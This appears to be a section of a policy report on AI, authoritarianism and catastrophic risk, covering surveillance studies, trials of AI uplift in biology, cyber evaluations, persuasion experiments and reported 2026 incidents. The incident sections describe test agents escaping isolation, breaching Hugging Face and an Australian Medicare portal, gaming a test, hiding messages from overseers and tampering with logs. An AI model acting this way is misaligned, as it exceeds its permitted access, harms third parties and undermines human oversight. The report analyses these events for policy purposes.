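In mature democracies, importing Chinese surveillance AI did not coincide with a decline in the quality of elections, though this doesn't show that the technology is harmless there. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) examined six AI systems through ten stages, from the original idea to oversight after launch. Three were British police vans with facial recognition; SlimmeCheck, which Amsterdam tested for screening welfare applications; and Flock Safety's network of number-plate cameras in the United States. The others were Israel's Lavender, which marked people as suspected militants for possible attack; Moscow's Sfera facial-recognition system; and a policing platform in Xinjiang, China.

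The researchers found that democracies and autocracies shared many of the features that enable authoritarian practices, although in different combinations. They had expected the features to differ greatly. Agencies gave police access to records that other departments had collected for administration, and some systems used traits that identified members of vulnerable groups. Officials who were supposed to check the software's decisions often did not do so properly, and weak regulation failed to deter misuse.

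Sania and colleagues also warn that dividing a system among several organisations does not necessarily make it safer. A security ministry that runs everything may escape formal oversight. But if a company owns the cameras, dozens of police forces share the images and another agency stores them, each can blame the others for mistakes.

Six cases are too few to show how often such features lead to abuse, especially because the researchers chose systems that fitted their definition of surveillance, predictive policing or information control and had enough public documentation. They also use "authoritarianism" to mean certain practices, such as intimidating people before they protest, as well as a type of government. Under the stricter definition used so far, police use of facial recognition does not make Britain authoritarian, since voters can still replace their government, as they did in 2024.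 The study is more useful for showing which safeguards a democracy would need to repair before a leader tried to abuse these systems.

### Mobile internet and trust in government

Other digital technology has worked against rulers. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya combined surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries with data on the spread of fast mobile internet between 2008 and 2017. On average, people approved of their government less after their region gained better access.

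This happened only where the government did not censor the internet, and the effect was stronger where newspapers and television were censored. A likely reason is that phones gave people news they could not get elsewhere. The Panama Papers, a huge leak of documents about offshore companies, exposed corruption among politicians. After the leak, people in regions with mobile internet became more likely to think their government was corrupt.

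Lower approval can help citizens remove a bad government, but it doesn't always make a country freer. As mobile internet spread in Europe, ruling parties lost votes to anti-establishment populists rather than to other opposition parties. Beraja and colleagues cite the study that found this among several in which communication technology or social media helped protest movements and populist parties. Some elected populists respect the limits on their power, while others, as in Venezuela, remove those limits.

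As with radio in Germany, the effect depended on who controlled the medium. A government that can censor the internet may avoid most of the damage to its popularity and still use the network to watch people. Facial recognition has helped rulers more than digital technology as a whole has, and uncensored mobile internet has helped them less, so looking at either alone gives a misleading estimate of the overall effect.

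### A decline that began before modern AI

Worldwide measures of democracy have been falling while these technologies spread. Freedom House, an American nonprofit that scores political rights and civil liberties in every country, reported in early 2025 that global freedom had declined for 19 years in a row. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden that combines the judgments of thousands of experts, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024, the first time in more than two decades that autocracies had outnumbered democracies. Freedom House's separate index of internet freedom fell for the 15th year in a row in its 2025 edition.

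These trends do not identify a cause. The general decline that Freedom House describes began in 2006, but facial recognition did not become reliable until the mid-2010s, so modern AI can't have started the decline. AI might have prolonged it, but so might economic crises, wars or voters' anger at established parties, and a worldwide average cannot separate these explanations.

Even a close correlation between surveillance and a country's score would be hard to interpret. In an internet-freedom index, government monitoring of people online lowers a country's score by definition, whether or not it helps the government stay in power. The study of exports partly avoids this problem by using separate information about elections, such as whether the opposition could compete. The scores also rely on human judgment, and experts who have become more pessimistic may mark a country down for behaviour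 they would once have overlooked.

### More technology and faster technology

The Chinese and export studies compare places or years with more of a technology to those with less, so they are evidence about the *level* of technology available to a ruler. No study has directly tested the effect of the *rate* for surveillance AI. Such a test would compare governments that received the same tools quickly with governments that received them slowly, and check whether courts and voters had time to respond in the slower cases.

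Chinese security agencies bought facial recognition within about three months of local unrest, but the underlying surveillance system took much longer to build. The Ministry of Public Security proposed the Golden Shield in 1998, and its first phase was not complete until 2005. This suggests that a government that already has cameras linked to identity databases can add better software quickly, so faster AI progress would help it sooner than it would help a government starting from nothing. Legislators who want to limit surveillance may have more time to act before a country builds these systems than after.

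The effect could be much larger or smaller with newer AI. Police could use the facial recognition in these studies to identify people in a crowd. A language model could also read the messages in which people planned to gather. Opponents of a government could use the same kind of model to search leaked records for corruption or translate banned news. The Chinese data can't show which use would matter more, and the studies didn't test whether machines could replace soldiers, which Davidson's coup scenarios depend on.

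Faster innovation would favour rulers if their tools improved sooner than their opponents', or if only rulers could use the improvements. Citizens could buy smartphones for themselves, but facial recognition on every street needs public cameras and a photograph of nearly everyone, so a government can use it on that scale far more easily than a protest group.

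## Controlled experiments: dangerous skills and persuasion

In a controlled experiment, researchers choose at random who gets a technology, whereas Chinese police decided for themselves whether to buy facial recognition. Because the choice is random, a later difference between the groups probably comes from the technology. Such experiments have tested whether AI helps untrained people with dangerous laboratory work, which bears on the catastrophe claim, and whether it persuades people better than human experts do, which bears on the control claim.

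### Can AI teach novices dangerous laboratory work?

A recipe for ruin is of little use to someone who can't follow it. According to METR, by early 2025 an OpenAI model had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether a beginner could use such answers to make an experiment work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory.

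Researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading AI models of mid-2025 and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups worked without a teacher for eight weeks on five tasks that together model how scientists make a virus from a known genetic sequence. None of the tasks involved a dangerous virus. The AI models ran without the filters that normally block hazardous requests.

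Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Biologists and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. People with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and more of them grew cells successfully (69% against 55%), though that gap could be due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

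With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the researchers would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it. They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. They chose this method after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned. Still, the upper end of the range suggests that the AI of mid-2025 did not triple a novice's chances.

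### Why the result may not hold for newer models

The trial measured particular models in the hands of particular users, and both have changed. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, of the biosecurity group SecureBio, worked with the research organisation RAND to find out where participants had gone wrong. They published their results in November 2026 as *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*

One task began with a planning step that needed no laboratory skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having passed this step, but only 12 of them completed the task, so the main obstacle seemed to be poor laboratory skill. But according to the participants' notebooks, only 29 had started their last attempt with a workable plan. If so, as many as 41% of those with a workable plan succeeded (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56). The AI models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and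 colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

The 29 may also have been better at laboratory work than the others, so good advice might not have brought everyone up to 41%. Newer models would also have to help novices more than the internet does, and only another trial can show whether they do.

AI helps novices much more when the whole task takes place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. The models often did better alone than with a novice. On one virology test, novices using AI scored 28%, while the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%. The novices therefore failed to use much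 of the models' ability, but they may use more of it as they gain practice or as the models need less prompting. About 90% of participants said they had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

No published laboratory trial appears to have tested the models of 2026. The developer Reflection has begun such trials, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). In a smaller exercise with no laboratory work, it asked novices to write a plan with help from either its own model, Beam, or a rival, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps novices, but the sample was small and included a large outlier, so the exercise could not have ruled out a moderate benefit.

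In the trial, Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials and split the work into separate tasks, whereas a real attacker would have to set up a laboratory and carry out the whole process, presumably in secret. But some attackers would know more than the trial's participants. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

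Risk need not rise in proportion to uplift either. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters said they would associate a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### What developers report about biological and chemical weapons

AI companies run their own tests before releasing a model. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with existing weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. A model reaches CB-2 if it could replace the extremely specialised experts a well-funded team would need to design and use a new weapon.

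*Section 2*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says the model probably crossed the CB-1 threshold because it could give specific information that would save even experts time. According to gentic.news, Anthropic judged that a later model, Mythos 5, met CB-1 but not CB-2, and put protective measures in place for both thresholds. Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5.1 did not meet CB-2, according to MCNAIR's independent review of the public evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, reported that it did not advance beyond the company's best.

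These judgments seem more worrying than the novice trial, but they are about newer models and are based on different evidence. A model can also save an expert time without helping a beginner enough to complete eight weeks of laboratory work.

The thresholds are also hard to apply. MCNAIR observes that Anthropic's assessment of CB-2 depends heavily on evaluations that take a lot of human work, and that the newest automated test it knew of dates from May. Without a good test for an ability, a company may fail to detect it and conclude that the model lacks it. The wording of a threshold can also change. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that CB-2 used to refer to assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and now requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification,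 but a model that substantially helped an expert team without replacing its best scientist might have met the old threshold and would not meet the new one.

### Simulated attacks on computer networks

Attacking computer networks requires no manual skill, and AI has improved at it very quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next best model completed an average of 16 steps.

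AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the first simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts. This was twice the earlier version's rate, but if the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance more than a third of the time. The newer version also completed a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of improvement because no model had completed that network before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first network in 3 of 10 attempts.

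AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long they take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI could not tell whether this was a lasting change. The two models solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, leaving little room to measure further progress.

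The simulated networks were easy targets because AISI gave the models access at the start, nobody was defending the networks, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. The results therefore show that AI can attack small, weakly protected networks, but not how well it would do against a bank with a security team.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes a stronger claim about its own model, GPT-6 Astra. It states that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. AI agents also broke into real organisations' systems in 2026. Still, most break-ins steal data or interrupt a service. An existential catastrophe would require something far worse, such as an attack that disabled many countries' essential systems beyond repair.

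### AI against expert persuaders

The best experiment on political influence compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations, most about British policy, with 6,923 people. Each participant rated a policy from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI model that argued for it, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. They compared the results with those of people who had chatted with an AI model about something non-political, to account for ratings that would have changed anyway.

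The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best in most groups could win £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies that everyone would argue about.

| Persuaders | Preparation | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | Seven days' notice of the policies | 6.9 points |
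| Top performers in an online persuasion contest | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters, coached | About 8 more hours, including practice against the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI | Instructions to persuade with information | About 13 points |

No human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

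AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were true, and participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up.

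AI also persuaded people to give more to charity. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Their partner was either AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the non-political chat, AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

Most of this influence faded. In September 2026 the researchers resurveyed 2,782 participants from the policy experiments, typically ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, the researchers gave participants a second chance to donate after four and a half months and found no lasting effect from either.

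### From a paid survey to a regime's propaganda

A dictatorship would use AI under very different conditions from those in the experiments. The participants were paid volunteers who read a stranger's arguments for 15 minutes, and people who distrust their government might not listen to its chatbot at all. Propaganda can also backfire, as Nazi radio did in some parts of Germany. Rulers may care less about sincere agreement than about obedience, which they can get through fear.

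Other differences would help a regime. It could repeat its message in every conversation a citizen has with an AI assistant, though Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations keep the effect from fading. It could censor the replies that an opposition party would make in a democracy. It would also lose little by lying if false claims persuade as well as true ones.

Getting an AI model to take the government's side may not be hard. *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian tendencies in 17 AI models, found that a simple instruction from the model's operator greatly strengthened those tendencies, and that only two models resisted it. The operator could be a company or a state. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign had equal access to the best AI, its developers could still decide which positions it would argue for. They also say that cheap persuasion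 could instead help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals.

The experiment is more relevant to how someone might win power in a democracy than to how an established dictator keeps it. A lasting two-point shift could matter in a close election, but the points measure agreement, not votes, and a campaign would first have to get many voters to chat for 14 minutes. According to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a short warning that AI may present information selectively also gives people some protection. A free press could spread such a warning, but a regime that controlled the press would have no reason to.

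### Ability, speed and defence

The evidence that AI out-persuades experts is much firmer than the evidence about whether it helps novices make viruses. One reason is sample size, since the persuasion evidence comes from thousands of conversations and the laboratory evidence includes only nine successes. Another is that AI can do the whole job when it persuades by text or attacks a simulated network, because everything happens on a screen, while in biology a person still has to do the physical work. Working scientists seem to have the same experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

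The average result is also a better guide to the risk from propaganda than to the risk of a pandemic. A propagandist needs to move many people a little, which the average shift measures. A pandemic could start with one success, so the most capable few matter more than the typical novice. Five people in the biology trial completed the core tasks without AI, and a trial of this size can't show how AI would affect the one person in a thousand with unusual talent and persistence.

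None of these experiments tested the effect of faster AI progress. Hong and colleagues compared people who had access to one generation of AI with people who had none, and Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with humans. AISI repeated its tests as new models appeared, so it could measure how quickly attackers' tools were improving, but not whether slower improvement would have left anyone safer, which depends on what defenders do with the extra time.

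Defenders can use AI too. AISI says they have reported significant advances in finding software weaknesses, and it is adding active defences to its simulated networks. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reported in November 2026 that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million from the government, to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a weapon. An experiment could test the effect of speed by giving security teams the same AI model one month, six months or a year before a simulated attack that also used it. If the teams with a year did no better than those with a month, extra time alone would help little in that setting.

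## The events of 2026: AI incidents and the controls that followed

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The company had no head start in preparing for the main model behind the attack, an experimental one that OpenAI had never released. This and the other events of 2026 are a rough test of whether fast progress produces danger, and whether danger produces authoritarian control. Nobody can compare them with a 2026 in which AI advanced more slowly, but they show how real companies, courts and governments behaved, whereas the scenarios describe only imagined behavior.

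### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have and meant to keep them off the internet. Chan and colleagues report that it had assigned roughly 1,200 agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, to work in isolation from one another. The agents got around the isolation, shared what they found and searched other companies' computers for answers to the test.

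They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

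Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose agent was responsible. OpenAI identified its models as the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The incident was far from an existential catastrophe. Nobody was hurt, the damage was repairable, and OpenAI could stop the test runs once it understood what was happening. The agents were trying to pass a test. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). The effort did not improve their scores, because many agents already had the answer and kept going to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

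A catastrophe would require AI that could keep running after its developer tried to shut it down and could do irreversible harm on an enormous scale. Chan and colleagues fear that more capable systems could form lasting networks outside their operators' computers. The July agents had limited versions of two abilities such a network would need. They gained a foothold on another company's cloud service and tried to tamper with the records of their own actions.

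The incident is more worrying for what it shows about oversight. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but staff on duty decided the test could continue. In early July the security team repaired the system the agents had been using, which erased their message board. The people leading the repair did not know how much the agents had been communicating, so testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built another board. On 20 July, about eight weeks after the internal team first noticed the agents' behaviour, OpenAI linked its models to the break-in.

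The agents also worked much faster than the people responsible for them. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face, another told it to go ahead and set a deadline of six minutes. The agents' speed is evidence about the level of technology, but not much evidence about the rate of progress.

Slower progress might have given OpenAI time to understand its warnings before it tested a more capable model. But OpenAI had those warnings for weeks and kept testing, so more time might have made little difference unless its teams also changed how they shared information. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models hacked real systems during tests, so the problem is not confined to OpenAI. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions, which would be dangerous at any pace of progress.

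### The Medicare portal

A second incident had already happened by then, but OpenAI did not know about it. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. After one agency's system blocked its access to some data, the agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and copied unpublished statistics and some internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

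Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to parliament to trace how news of the breach reached the Australian government. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed the Australian agency's address for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff saw the message the next day, and the prime minister's office heard of it nine days after it was sent.

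| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email | 29 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days |

Even less was at stake here than at Hugging Face. The agent took general statistics, and Prime Minister Albanese called the hack minor but unacceptable. But the Australian government did not know for 83 days that an AI system had broken into one of its computers. An agent doing something much worse might have gone unnoticed for just as long.

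The largest delay came from a lack of monitoring, and the second largest from OpenAI's slowness to tell anyone. Fast progress need not cause either problem. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests. He said this had allowed it to warn the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). Oversight can therefore improve quickly, though OpenAI improved it only after the failures became public.

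### Whom the new controls limit

Most responses to these incidents limited AI developers. If danger leads to authoritarian control, the responses should have given someone new power over ordinary people instead.

| Response | Whom it limits | Who oversees it | Effect on who has the best AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses in training | OpenAI | OpenAI | Rivals may catch up |
| Cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI and its customers | OpenAI | The company may keep a better model than the public has |
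| Closer monitoring of models in use | Staff and customers | OpenAI | Little direct effect |
| European Union's AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | European Commission and courts | Compliance may be hardest for small developers |
| Australia's planned law | Developers, including those of open models | A new regulator | May discourage free release of models |

#### Limits that companies set for themselves

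OpenAI locked away the experimental model after the July break-in and delayed some of its training. In September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, after cutting off internet access and having teams of AI agents search for ways out, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

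*OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI also called off the release of an update to its best model, partly because the update did badly on tests of honesty. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that this was days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, and that the two companies are competing fiercely for business customers. Both have said that pacing the development of AI would make sense, but each has a strong reason not to fall behind by waiting.

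OpenAI also decides for itself when to stop and when to resume. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) says that an internal advisory group may review the company's safety decisions and that a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. Two outside research groups given some access, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

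Unlike a pause in training, which leaves nobody with the new model, a cancelled release may leave only the company with access to it. If OpenAI kept using an unreleased model for its own research, it would have the exclusive access that Forethought considers a route to power. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage in July, so rules that apply only to public products would not cover similar models.

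Some of the new safeguards also involve private companies watching their customers, which is the closest the response to the incidents has come to general surveillance. OpenAI now monitors its most advanced models in most of the settings where people use them. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the Australian committee that the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records for similar intrusions and found none on Australian sites. Such searches can catch a rogue agent. But if many of the records belong to customers, they also contain much of what people read, write and worry about, and a government that obtained them could search them for dissent.

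#### Laws and regulators

Australia was already working on AI rules before it heard about the Medicare breach. The government published a list of safety priorities in July, and a parliamentary committee was appointed in August, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). The breach made the work more urgent. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

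Developers will have to report breaches within a fixed time, and those that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. A new regulator will evaluate models independently and punish companies that break the rules. The government is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent an AI model from causing harm. OpenAI is unlikely to face consequences, because the hack did not clearly break an existing law.

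OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome mandatory reporting, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Large companies may find such rules easier to accept than small ones. The Australian plan also requires evaluation of open models, which anyone can download and run. If evaluation is expensive, universities might stop publishing their models, leaving a few companies in control of more of the technology.

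The plan is also moving at a normal pace for a democratic government, which is slower than AI development. In September a minister hoped to introduce legislation before the end of the year, but by December the government expected to introduce it in 2027. OpenAI, by comparison, cancelled one model and released the next in less than two months.

The European Union already had a law, the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 it has given the European Commission the power to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover an experimental model like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

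Chan and colleagues, whose group includes OpenAI's chief scientist, describe this as a general weakness. They say existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI that companies use for their own research or do not specify what companies must report. They recommend standard reports to governments and independent auditors on how much of the research AI is doing, how companies supervise it and what has gone wrong. Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, they want governments to prepare before progress accelerates.

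These measures fall far short of the world government that Thiel expects fear to produce. They apply to companies, courts can review them, and elected parliaments can repeal them. In the United States, the main official response to the Hugging Face break-in by late August came from individual states, whose attorneys general sent a subpoena or asked OpenAI to preserve documents. But the incidents of 2026 killed nobody and most people never noticed them, so they are a weak test of how voters and governments would respond to a disaster.

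### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The sharpest conflict over state power in 2026 was between the US Defense Department and Anthropic. It began five months before the Hugging Face break-in and was not about slowing AI down. The department was using Anthropic's model, Claude, in classified systems. American forces reportedly used it in the January operation to capture Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026).

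The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed it to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports. When negotiations collapsed in late February, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, which meant military contractors might have to stop using Claude. President Trump also told all federal agencies to stop using it.

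"Lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds, because the government can buy information about ordinary Americans, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out, according to Tom's Hardware. A record of where someone's phone has been reveals little until someone connects it to the owner's purchases, friends and political donations. AI could do this for an entire population without a staff as large as the Stasi's.

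The dispute does not show that the department was planning mass surveillance. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, said her ruling was about how the department had treated the company, not how it wanted to use Claude. In her first decision, in March, she wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude".

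In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'", Fortune (2026) reported. According to MeriTalk, she upheld the company's claims under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and its claim that the government had denied it due process. The department remained free to choose another supplier. The EFF (2026), a digital-rights group that had supported Anthropic in court, called the government's action an obvious act of illegal retribution.

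But the department had also used a second law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld its decision under that law by two votes to one. The law that Lin considered refers to sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers risks from "any person". The majority concluded that the second law applies even if the supplier has no hostile intent, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements about safety.

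The judges accepted that the department had reason to worry. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that officials feared people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a military operation. The dissenting judge thought this law, too, required malicious intent.

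The appeals court also considered it relevant that Anthropic trains Claude and could in theory send it updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). This resembles Forethought's concern about secret loyalties. An army that depends on one company's AI has good reason to ask who controls it. Many people would also rather have an elected government than a company's executives decide how to fight a war.

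That is a good argument for changing suppliers, but the department went further. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the ruling may let the government use a law traditionally aimed at hostile or compromised suppliers against any American company whose restrictions conflict with its needs. Other AI companies now know they could face the same designation if they refuse. If they drop their own limits, a future president who wanted to misuse AI would meet less resistance.

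The department also acted before giving Anthropic the hearing that the law normally requires. It argued that the matter was too urgent, and the appeals court treated the failure as harmless. Officials cited national security to skip an ordinary safeguard, as people who fear authoritarian control would expect. In this case, though, the government was demanding fewer restrictions on AI.

The United States still fell well short of authoritarian control. Anthropic sued the government twice, won once and kept criticising it in public. The company says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars, but it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November. On 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the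 court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the president in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion remains in force in the meantime.

*'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank aligned with President Trump supported the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic by citing the company's own warnings about the threat from advanced models. A company that describes its product as dangerous gives the state a reason to want control over that product, even if the company meant the warning as an argument for restraint.

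### The case against slowing down

People who oppose any slowdown can cite the same events. The incidents were embarrassing but did little lasting harm, and OpenAI strengthened its defences within months. The Pentagon's behaviour also suggests that giving governments more power over AI is dangerous. Officials who punished one company for refusing a contract term could use a licensing system to reward companies that cooperated.

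Their best argument is that if careful companies stop while rivals continue, attackers will eventually have tools as good as those that defenders gave up developing. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open ones, will soon be able to do what its agents did in July. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. With so little time, defenders need AI that can find flaws before attackers do.

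This is a much better argument against one company pausing alone than against rules that apply to all companies. It also supports giving defenders early access to new models, which would not require faster progress overall. The downside of OpenAI's September pause, which lasted less than a month, was that customers waited a few weeks longer for a better version of Astra. A pause of several years would have far greater downsides, and nothing in 2026 tested one.

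Faster discovery is also of limited use if people are slow to act on it. While testing its defences in the autumn, OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a tool that many websites use to compress data. Brotli's maintainers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they had not released a new version, so most users went without the fix for about eight months.

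## Surveys and forecasts: what experts fear and expect

The events of 2026 showed how companies and governments react to limited failures, but not how likely an existential catastrophe is. Researchers can't calculate that likelihood from past cases, because there are none, so they have asked people who know AI well what they expect. The answers are only opinions, but they show which worries are common and where people disagree.

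### How AI researchers rate the dangers

The research project AI Impacts has run the longest series of such surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues analysed the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). The latest round took place in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio described them in detail in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

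Both rounds included a question about how likely future progress in AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table compares the two.

| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invited | 18,459 | 19,874 |
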